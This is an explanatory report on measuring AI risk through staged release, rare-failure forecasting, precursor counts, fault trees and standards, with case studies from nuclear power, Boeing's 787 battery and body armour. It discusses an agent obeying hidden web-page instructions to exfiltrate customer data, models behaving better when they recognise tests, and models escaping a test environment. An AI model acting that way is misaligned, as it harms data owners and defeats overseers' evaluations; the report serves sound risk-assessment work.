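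A drug also stays the same chemical in every phase. If Nolla Health replaces its model after the 300th patient, a clean record at 500 patients no longer supports a limit of 0.6%. The new model's record would cover at most 200 patients, which supports a limit of about 1.5%. A rule for staged release therefore has to specify which changes send the system back to an earlier stage.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

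Staged release can also give other people time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

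On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The restricted release had lasted about two months, long enough to repair some software but short for a full uplift study.

The organisations in the restricted programme were defending their own systems, so they had no reason to disguise an attack as a harmless request. Their experience could show what the model was capable of, but not how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, because Fable 5 was a different product. Anthropic needed separate evidence about those safeguards, and some of it could only come from red teamers or the public.

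Utah's pilot and the Mythos release need different measures of success. Utah can widen access when the error rate is low enough. For Mythos, a long period without misuse would have been reassuring only about the selected organisations. A better test for wider access would have been how many serious flaws the defenders had fixed and how well the new safeguards resisted attack.

### When trials take longer than a model lasts

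The biology trial began in June 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By then, every developer in the trial had newer models. Researchers can't rerun such a study as they would a benchmark, because each new model needs new participants. A standard that required a full trial before every release would either delay releases by months or force regulators to rely on results for older models.

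Reusable protocols would shorten the delay. A laboratory could keep the same tasks, scoring rules, ethics approval and recruitment channels, and enrol new people for each important new model. It would also know from the last round how often people succeed without AI, and so avoid the biology trial's mistake about statistical power. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that shared libraries of tasks would bring large economies of scale.

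In medicine, platform trials can add and drop treatments while the trial continues. The UK's RECOVERY trial compared several treatments for COVID-19 with the same group of patients receiving usual care. An AI trial could similarly test three models against one control group. But it would have to keep recruiting control participants, since people in 2027 may have better search tools and more experience with AI than people in 2026.

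Not every release needs a new trial. If a small update hardly changes a model's benchmark scores and simulated failure rates, the previous trial may still be a fair guide. A large jump in ability is a good reason to run another. A standard could set in advance how large a jump calls for a new trial, although choosing that threshold would take some guesswork until researchers have trials of several generations to compare.

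### Early users and wider harms

The first users of a new system are rarely typical. People who sign up for an AI prescriber may be younger than other patients, more comfortable with technology and less likely to have complicated medical histories. Suppose 2% of all patients have a condition that rules out one of the treatments. Even if the first 500 patients were typical, only about ten would have the condition. Ten correct prescriptions would still leave an upper limit of 26% on the error rate for that group.

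The regulator can respond by setting minimum numbers for important groups before supervision loosens. It can also admit applicants in random order. An expert in Paskov and colleagues' study pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway because they can't supply everyone at once. If chance or server capacity decides who gets access first, researchers can compare those people with the ones still waiting. This costs far less than a separate trial and includes real customers, but it is unreliable if the most enthusiastic customers go first.

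Hostile users are harder to include, because attackers may not apply for a programme that checks their identity. Red teamers can partly substitute for them during the limited stage, if the developer has them test the system with the same safeguards that the public will face.

Limiting who can use a system also fails to contain some harms. An acne prescription affects one patient, but an agent with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, before OpenAI had given any customers access. Thieves may copy a model's weights, and a developer that publishes the weights can't return to an earlier stage. The number of users is therefore a poor way to define a release stage for an agent. The developer should also limit what the agent can reach, for example by letting it only read files at first, then change them, and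 later send material outside the company.

### Stopping rules

A staged release provides little protection if the developer decides what counts as a bad result after seeing it. A company that has announced a launch date has a strong incentive to explain away a few errors. Clinical researchers address this problem by writing down in advance which results will stop a trial, and they often give the data to an independent committee.

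The rule has to balance the risk of stopping a good system against the risk of continuing with a bad one. Suppose Utah considered an error rate of 1% acceptable and 5% unacceptable. The table shows how often three possible rules would stop a system with each error rate during the first 100 patients.

| Stop after | System with a 1% error rate | System with a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error | 63% | 99% |
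| 3 errors | 8% | 88% |
| 5 errors | 0.3% | 56% |

Stopping after one error would usually halt a system that the state considers good enough. Waiting for five errors would let the bad system through almost half the time. Stopping after three is a sensible compromise for acne creams. For a treatment that can kill, the state might accept the false alarms and stop after one error, or use separate rules for minor and serious errors.

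Repeated checks need a stricter threshold. If researchers test for a difference at the usual 5% level five times as data accumulate, and stop at the first significant result, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The same problem affects a developer who checks a dashboard every day and expands access on the first good day. Statisticians have standard methods for spreading the permitted 5% over several planned checks, so a protocol only has to name the method and the dates of the checks.

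The plan should also define what it means to stop. Utah could return to having a physician approve each prescription, and patients would still get their treatment. A company whose staff have come to depend on an AI agent may find it much harder to switch the agent off. The plan should therefore name the person who can order the stop and the older system or staff who will take over. It should state what evidence would allow a restart, including how many new cases must pass without an error after the repair.

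## Estimating rare and severe failures that no record contains

A trial with a few hundred people will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Even a random sample of 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a chat service with 10 million conversations a day would have about one every day. Evaluators would need a random sample of about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can instead infer the rate from more frequent events, such as prompts that nearly cause the failure, accidents that somebody stopped in time, or faults in individual safeguards.

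### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record of river levels. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI.

Their method starts with a set of test prompts and an elicitation probability for each, meaning the chance that the model gives the harmful answer if someone sends the prompt once. If the model refuses a prompt 9,999 times in 10,000, its elicitation probability is 0.0001, and a single try would almost certainly make the prompt look harmless. Evaluators convert each probability p to a score:

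ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores. Near the top of the ranking, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. If one prompt in n scores above ψ(n), the line is:

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The evaluators estimate a and b from the ten points, set n to the number of prompts they expect in real use, and convert the score back to a probability. The table shows a made-up case with 1,000 test prompts.

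| Share of prompts at least this risky | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. A developer could therefore expect one prompt in 100,000 to produce the harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although hardly any test prompt produced it more than once in 10,000 tries.

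Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

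Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any answers. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

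Small risks can also add up across many prompts. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure together have a 63% chance of causing at least one. The same method can forecast this combined risk. With 1,000 test prompts, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method has since had mixed results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that estimates from 30% of a set of harmful requests reliably forecast the worst cases in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so the 30% contained other wordings of nearly every request in the 70%. Real users' requests are unlikely to resemble the tested ones so closely.

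*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One likely reason is that a small sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. In another experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the sample contained no attacks, a forecast line fitted to its ordinary prompts did not predict them.

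Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In the experiment with the optimised attacks, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. However, they warn that training against a risk score can make that score a worse measure of what people care about, so evaluators would need other tests that the developer had not used in training.

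Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the sample. Going from 1,000 prompts to 10 billion would mean extrapolating over seven orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear that far. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population.

### Oversampling risky cases

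Evaluators who know where failures are likely can sample more from those areas and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 10 million daily conversations are about dangerous chemicals, and experts have time to check 10,000 replies. A random sample would include only about ten of the chemical conversations. The experts instead check 5,000 replies from the chemical group and 5,000 from the rest.

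| Group | Conversations a day | Replies checked | Conversations each reply represents | Failures found | Estimated failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chemicals | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Everything else | 9,990,000 | 5,000 | 1,998 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 20 failures a day, or 2 in a million conversations. A simple random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one.

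The estimate is weakest in the second row. By the zero-failure bound, 5,000 replies without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.06%, which would mean 6,000 failures a day among the other conversations. Oversampling gives a good estimate for the risky group, but the estimate of the total is only as reliable as the evaluators' reasons for believing that failures are rare elsewhere.

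Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's possible answers to one prompt. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal signals to push it towards harmful answers. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

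Here k is the number of answers, p and q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give answer xᵢ, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the unsafe model was 10,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate, sampling 500 answers from the original model would have had a 0.5% chance of finding a harmful one.

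On five small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, so it can't confirm the much lower probabilities that the researchers also report.

Testing each prompt only once can miss harmful answers that appear over repeated tries. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 tries, 74% had produced at least one. Wording also affects the risk. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, an innocent-looking rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt may therefore be nearly useless for another prompt with the same meaning.

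Importance sampling works badly if the unsafe version of the model fails in different ways from the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid making an unsafe version. They pause a batch of half-written answers at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading for the failure and drop some of the others. They give each answer a weight and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. They proved that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, although poor grouping makes it less precise. Both methods use the model's internal signals, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't run them. Both also rely on an automatic judge to recognise harmful answers.

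An estimate of zero for the probability of a rare failure can be misleading. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for prompts that trigger the event often found none and returned zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which may be preferable when missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. A standard should require evaluators to report how often their method misses events whose rate they already know.

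### Counting near misses

Nuclear plants rarely have severe accidents but more often have faults that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a programme to study these precursors in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

NRC staff read plant operators' event reports and inspectors' findings. For each potentially serious event, they calculate the chance that it would have severely damaged the reactor core if other equipment had also failed. An event usually counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million.

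The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how staff sorted that year's 165 event reports. They set aside 141 at the first screening and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. In one case, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply and shut down, and its emergency generators started. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

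The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which a count of events would not have shown.

An AI company could do a similar calculation. Suppose its agents have 32 near misses in a year. In 30 of them, a filter stopped the agent early, and the company estimates that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a serious accident. In the other two, an employee happened to notice what the agent was doing, and the company estimates the chance at 1 in 20 each. The expected number of accidents is 30 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.13 a year, or about one every eight years. The two incidents caught by an employee account for more than three quarters of that total.

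Estimating those chances is the hard part. The NRC can use detailed models of each plant and long records of how often pumps and generators fail. The AI company would have to estimate how often an employee happens to be watching. It would also need to find its near misses, and better monitoring could make the company look more dangerous because it would notice more of them.

According to the National Academy of Engineering, the NRC programme mainly aims to estimate the risk from all US plants together rather than from each plant. That would be a sensible aim for AI too, since a single developer may have too few serious near misses for a stable estimate. But developers would have to agree on what counts as a near miss before anyone could combine their figures.

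### Building fault and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps and estimates each one separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the method's two main tools. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first event and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works.

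Suppose an office worker's AI agent reads web pages, some of which contain hidden instructions to send customer data to a thief. A fault tree would start with the theft. For data to leave by this route, the agent must obey the instructions and the filter must miss the message and a reviewer must approve it. Other branches would cover different routes, such as a stolen password. The event tree would start with the malicious page:

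| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a malicious page | 1,000 times a year |
| It obeys the instructions | 2% |
| The filter misses the outgoing message | 10% |
| The reviewer approves it | 20% |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.4 thefts a year. Evaluators can make this estimate without having seen a theft, because they can test the agent, the filter and the reviewer separately.

Each percentage has to apply to the cases that got past the previous step, because safeguards often fail together. If the filter misses 50% rather than 10% of the messages from agents that have obeyed hidden instructions, the estimate rises to two thefts a year. Evaluators should therefore test the filter on such messages.

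Several recent works try to adapt this approach to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that other industries have used the approach successfully when they had little historical data and had to combine test results with expert opinion, but acknowledges that advanced AI goes beyond what the traditional methods can handle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on fault trees, structured expert surveys and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others).

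*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for updating an estimate as evidence arrives. In the example above, experts might start with a 10% miss rate for the filter, weighted as 20 tests. If the filter then misses 38 of 180 real test messages, the updated estimate is (2 + 38) / (20 + 180), or 20%. Test results soon outweigh the experts' initial opinion when evaluators can test a step, but the estimate for a step they can't test is still just that opinion.

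A tree is useful even when its numbers are poor, because critics can see which safeguards the safety claim depends on. But it can't include a route to failure that nobody thought of, and a precise total can make people forget this.

### The Boeing 787 battery

The lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 are a well-documented case of a new technology that engineers had to assess without a record. In 2004, when Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) it wanted to use them, the 787 looked likely to be the first airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The 787's safety assessment included a fault tree.

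According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. A cell vents when it overheats and releases gas, smoke or hot liquid. Boeing's design requirement for smoke was a probability below 1 in 10 million. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, two batteries failed within nine days, one on a parked aircraft in Boston and the other on a flight in Japan.

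If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours would have been 0.0052. The chance of two or more is:

1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135, or about 1 in 74,000

Bad luck is therefore a very poor explanation. Suppose an engineer had been 99% sure of Boeing's figure and had given a 1% chance to a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours. After exactly two failures in 52,000 hours, the engineer should have lowered the chance that Boeing's figure was right to about 1 in 57. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, which is more than 120 times Boeing's estimated rate.

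The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had already sold, none of which had failed. That may have been enough data. Even allowing for the 16 cells on each 787, the zero-failure bound would have supported Boeing's figure if the industrial cells had run continuously for about four years without a failure. But the industrial cells had somewhat different chemistry and didn't fly, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used or the conditions they would face.

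Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not make the neighbouring cells overheat. Boeing based this mainly on one test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a cell. The cell released smoke and warmed its neighbours, but they didn't vent. The test used a pre-production battery at a typical temperature and without the electrical grounding it would have on an aircraft. In Boston, the overheating spread from one cell to the other seven.

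Tests after the failures showed how much the results depended on the test set-up. Japanese investigators drove a nail through one cell in each of three batteries. The overheating spread in the two batteries grounded as they were on the aircraft, but not in the third, which was ungrounded. US investigators found that it could also spread in an ungrounded battery at its maximum operating temperature. An AI developer makes a similar mistake by testing an agent in a closed environment with harmless permissions and then giving it a company's real passwords.

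Because of this assumption, Boeing's safety assessment did not analyse how a short circuit in one cell could set off the whole battery. Boeing had identified overcharging as the only known cause of venting with fire and had designed strong protections against it. Better estimates for the failures it did analyse would not have revealed the one it left out. There was a warning in November 2006, when a development battery caught fire at a supplier's building. Investigators never established the cause but suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In a precursor analysis, that fire might have carried more weight than one successful nail test.

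After the failures, Boeing changed the battery to make short circuits less likely and to stop overheating from spreading. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure protects passengers even if the new estimate of the failure rate is also wrong.

### New abilities, attackers and models that notice tests

The table shows how well each method copes with three conditions that are common in frontier AI.

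| Method | The failure needs a new ability | Someone causes it deliberately | The model behaves better in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value extrapolation | Works only if test prompts use the ability | Poor, because attackers change their prompts | Underestimates the risk |
| Importance sampling | Works if evaluators know which failure to look for | Useful for known attacks | Underestimates the risk |
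| Precursor analysis | Works after real use begins | Useful if attackers make failed attempts first | Works if monitors catch near misses in real use |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Works if somebody thinks of the new route | Useful for testing safeguards, poor for predicting attempts | Can include it as a possibility, but with a guessed probability |

The two sampling methods are the most precise but also the most fragile, because both depend on how the model responds to test prompts. If it recognises the test and refuses more often than it would in real use, every elicitation probability will be too low, and neither a closer linear fit nor better weights will correct that. Steering a model towards harm can reveal answers it would normally hide, but importance sampling then weights them by how likely the original model is to give them during the test.

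Evaluators can measure how often pages contain hidden instructions, but they would have to guess the chance that a criminal group will spend six months attacking one company. That chance depends on what the group wants and what it learns about the defences. Evaluators can avoid the guess by assuming that the attack takes place and measuring how often the safeguards stop it. A standard could reasonably require that result without requiring the yearly probability of an attack.

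Precursor analysis can't be applied to a new ability right away, because near misses appear only once people or agents have begun to use the ability. Fault trees can be ready earlier, but they cover only dangers that somebody has imagined. These limits make containment more valuable. If a developer can show that an agent has no route to the internet, it doesn't need to know how often the agent would try to use one. The developer does need good evidence that the route is closed, and a description of the design is not enough, because OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to isolate them.

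### When the numbers have to come from experts

Some steps in a risk assessment will have no data, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. Omitting a step because nobody can measure it amounts to giving it a probability of zero, as happened with the spread of overheating in the Boeing 787's battery. Experts can at least give an estimate that others can challenge. They may also know things that no test has recorded, such as where most beginners fail in a laboratory procedure.

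The accuracy of expert estimates is much less certain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and too little to common ones that attract less attention. Some estimates for the space shuttle were badly wrong. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate close to the engineers' estimate and more than 1,000 times management's.

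Experts on AI can misjudge the probabilities of much more common events. Before their biology trial, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates that were about three times too high for novices without AI and eight times too high for those with it. These were planning assumptions, not a formal survey of experts, but the researchers had the real figures within months. There is little reason to expect better guesses about an event that happens once in 10 million conversations.

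Structured methods can remove some of the error in expert estimates. In a Delphi survey, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of what the others wrote, and revise their answers. This makes it harder for a senior or confident person to dominate, though it can't correct a mistake that everybody shares. Organisers can also include questions whose answers they will soon know, such as how often the next model will obey hidden instructions in a set of test pages. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, organisers can give that expert's estimates less weight.

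A good record on such questions is still weak evidence that an expert can tell a probability of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million. It is therefore better to ask experts about the individual steps that could lead to a catastrophe than about the catastrophe itself. For example, a later experiment can measure how often a tired reviewer approves a suspicious message.

Evaluators should also calculate how the experts' uncertainty affects the total. In the data theft example, suppose each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the rate could be anywhere from one theft in 200 years to 32 a year. If accurate measurements of the filter and the reviewer confirmed the original estimates, the range would narrow to between one theft in 23 years and about four a year. That is still wide, so the company should next measure how often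 its agents encounter malicious pages and how often they obey them.

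## How a test becomes a standard and how standards are corrected

Before a laboratory's test can become a standard, someone has to negotiate its wording and approve it. Someone also has to correct the standard when it turns out to be wrong.

### From proposal to revision

Suppose a laboratory has a good test of how often AI agents obey instructions hidden in web pages, and wants to turn it into an international standard. It would probably take the test to SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The work then goes through six steps:

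1. A national standards body proposes the project. The member countries vote on whether to accept it, and several of them must promise to supply experts.
2. The experts write a draft. They have to agree on what counts as a hidden instruction, how many pages to test and how to score an agent that obeys half of one.
3. The member countries comment on the draft, and the experts respond.
4. The countries vote on a near-final text for 12 weeks. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
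5. After publication, laboratories test products against the standard, and certification bodies may issue certificates to products that conform.
6. The committee reviews the standard at least every five years and decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with three versions in between, which is about one release every two months. At that pace, OpenAI would release about 18 models while the committee worked on the hidden-instruction test.

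Some of that time is useful because it lets a small company object that it can't afford the test, or a rival explain how a bad product might pass. The delay also matters less for the parts of a standard that rarely need to change. NIST's two error rates for face searches have stayed in use through many generations of software. A rule for counting obeyed instructions could last as long, but the test's web pages would need replacing, because attackers will invent new tricks and developers may train on the old ones.

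### Where the AI testing standards stand

In March 2025, NIST announced a project to speed up this process by writing "zero drafts" of standards. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that a draft should reach the standards committee at an advanced stage, which could shorten drafting.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline of the planned text, defines testing as following a fixed, repeatable procedure to measure something specific. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. For example, a supplier could verify that a model sorts claims into the 12 categories in its contract, but only the benefits office using the model could validate that this sorting helps it pay the right people.

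The outline describes a framework for planning evaluations, without technical detail, because "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization". Even this modest document has taken a long time. A NIST presentation (2026) shows that both zero drafts were still outlines on 27 March 2026. In May, NIST announced a task group for the testing draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released its first full draft in July, but that draft covers public documentation of AI models and datasets. The full testing draft does not seem to have appeared since.

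Once it does, it will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If both committees accept it, NIST will have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. A draft that reached SC 42 in early 2027 and took the usual three years would become a standard in 2030.

Another ISO and IEC document, technical specification TS 4213 from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of machine learning systems that sort items into classes. The 42119 series covers testing AI systems more broadly, and its planned parts include red teaming and text-generating systems. However, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, cites a 2024 finding that relatively few of the SC 42 committee's projects had focused on measurement, and that none dealt with measuring how deployed AI affects society.

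In Europe, the delay in writing standards has affected the law. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The standards would be voluntary but very attractive to companies, because regulators presume that a company following them meets the matching legal requirements. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

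These European standards mainly concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Separate duties and a code of practice cover the most capable general-purpose models. A company that uses a frontier model for hiring would need the new standards, but they would not include a test of the model's ability to help with a weapon.

### Where body armour's numbers came from

The US standard for police body armour shows how such numbers arise and how long they can last. The predecessor of the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, published the first version in March 1972 after working with a laboratory at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Police Body Armor Standards and Testing* (1992), a report for Congress, traces the standard's history.

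Researchers based the threat levels on guns and ammunition that anyone could buy. They fired factory ammunition from real handguns, measured the bullets' speed and set the test speeds near the top of the range. The 1972 version had three levels, from small handguns up to armour-piercing rifle bullets. The levels depended on data about weapons, so researchers could set them without years of records from police vests.

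A bullet that fails to penetrate a bulletproof vest can still drive the vest into the wearer's chest and kill them. To measure this risk, testers put the vest on a block of clay, shoot it and measure the dent in the clay. The 1972 standard described how to measure the dent but gave the maximum depth as "not yet established". The next version, in December 1978, set the maximum at 44 mm.

The 44 mm figure came from experiments in the 1970s. Army researchers put seven layers of Kevlar on 14 anaesthetised goats and shot them with .38-calibre bullets at about 240 metres per second. None of the goats had serious injuries, and all were alive a day later, when the researchers killed them for examination. The researchers also fired 17 shots at the same armour on blocks of gelatin. The dents averaged 47.4 mm, with a standard deviation of 3.3 mm. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the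 medical team subtracted one standard deviation from the average to get 44 mm.

The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) instead describes 44 mm as the average dent in gelatin, but the 17 measurements fit the earlier account better. Such a basic point should not be in doubt, but nobody had documented the reasons for the limit, so the Office of Technology Assessment had to reconstruct them from Army reports and interviews.

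Clay later replaced gelatin because gelatin springs back, so measuring the dent required expensive high-speed film. The comparison of the two materials relied on one shot into each, and the evidence covered only one kind of bullet and one kind of armour. The Army began tests with more powerful handguns, but the money ran out. The official in charge, Lester Shubin, later argued that a more powerful bullet should not be allowed a deeper dent, so 44 mm was probably the most the standard should permit. No research showed whether the limit for more powerful bullets should be lower.

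The limit has nevertheless worked fairly well for soft vests, partly because clay dents more easily than a living chest. The National Research Council estimated that a 44 mm dent in clay corresponds to about 34 mm in a goat. *Behind armor blunt trauma* later re-created 47 real shootings in a laboratory. Those that had caused only minor injuries, such as bruises, left dents averaging 29.2 mm. This is consistent with a 44 mm limit but doesn't show where serious injury begins.

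The National Research Council found that the clay test had no medical validation for the hard plates that stop rifle bullets. In tests with human cadavers, injuries varied widely with bullet speed, while the depth of the dent in clay hardly changed. Even so, engineers had long relied on the old goat and clay experiments by the time Army Times' *Army's blunt trauma tests on pigs, cadavers may aid body armor designs* (2024) described newer research. A provisional pass mark for an AI model could last just as long, because leaving it unchanged would make later results easier to compare.

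### Vests that passed when new and failed when used

The 1978 version also required laboratories to test vests wet, because researchers had found that water weakened a common vest material. The Office of Technology Assessment asked why nobody tested vests cold, hot or covered in powdered sugar. The answer was that the materials then in use had no known weakness to those conditions. The test therefore depended on what people knew about existing materials, and a new material could fail in a different way.

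Zylon, a very strong synthetic fibre, was such a material. Manufacturers had good commercial reasons to make vests thinner and lighter. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005), more than 260 models containing Zylon, from 16 manufacturers, met the standard. The standard required tests only on new vests. By 2003, police may have had more than 240,000 vests containing Zylon.

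That summer, a bullet went through the front of a police officer's Zylon vest in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, and seriously injured him. It was the first case reported to NIJ in which a compliant vest appeared to have let through a bullet it was designed to stop. In November the US Attorney General ordered an investigation, and NIJ began collecting used vests and shooting each one six times.

| Result | "Worst case" vests, tested dry | Wider sample, tested wet | Total |
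|---|---|---|---|
| Vests tested | 28 | 75 | 103 |
| At least one bullet went through | 12 (43%) | 48 (64%) | 60 (58%) |
| No bullet went through, but a dent was too deep | 14 (50%) | 25 (33%) | 39 (38%) |
| Met all the requirements for new vests | 2 (7%) | 2 (3%) | 4 (4%) |

The percentages are not exact failure rates for all Zylon vests. NIJ had planned to test nearly 500 vests in the wider sample, but manufacturers were already buying vests back. The difference between dry and wet tests may also explain why the supposed worst cases did better. Still, only four of 103 vests met every requirement, and the sampling problems can't plausibly explain a result that bad.

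Officers could not have spotted the bad vests, because neither age nor visible wear predicted the test result. Bullets went through 35 of the 53 vests that were less than five years old. Yarn from the vests in the first group had lost an average of 41% of its strength, probably because moisture and light had broken part of the Zylon molecule. Toyobo, the fibre's manufacturer, had reported in a technical bulletin revised in 2001 that heat, humidity and light weakened it. This information was available before the shooting, but the standard did not require anyone to act on it.

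Hundreds of thousands of vests in daily use had produced only one reported failure, but few vests ever get shot, so this long record contained very little evidence of how well they stop bullets. If 58% of used vests would fail, a laboratory that shot just five of them would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, so NIJ needed to test a few used vests rather than a larger sample of new ones.

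The equivalent check for an AI service is to repeat the release tests several months later on the version customers are then using, with its current instructions, tools and filters. This takes little extra work because the tests already exist.

NIJ corrected the standard in two stages. In August 2005 it issued interim requirements while it worked on a better test. A manufacturer had to submit evidence that a vest would keep its protection throughout the warranty period, or have a company officer certify in writing that the company had such evidence and would hand it over on demand. NIJ could also issue a notice about a dangerous material, and any model containing it would lose its compliant status until the manufacturer proved that the model would last. NIJ advised law enforcement officers to keep wearing Zylon vests until they got new ones, because a weakened vest still protected them better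 than no vest.

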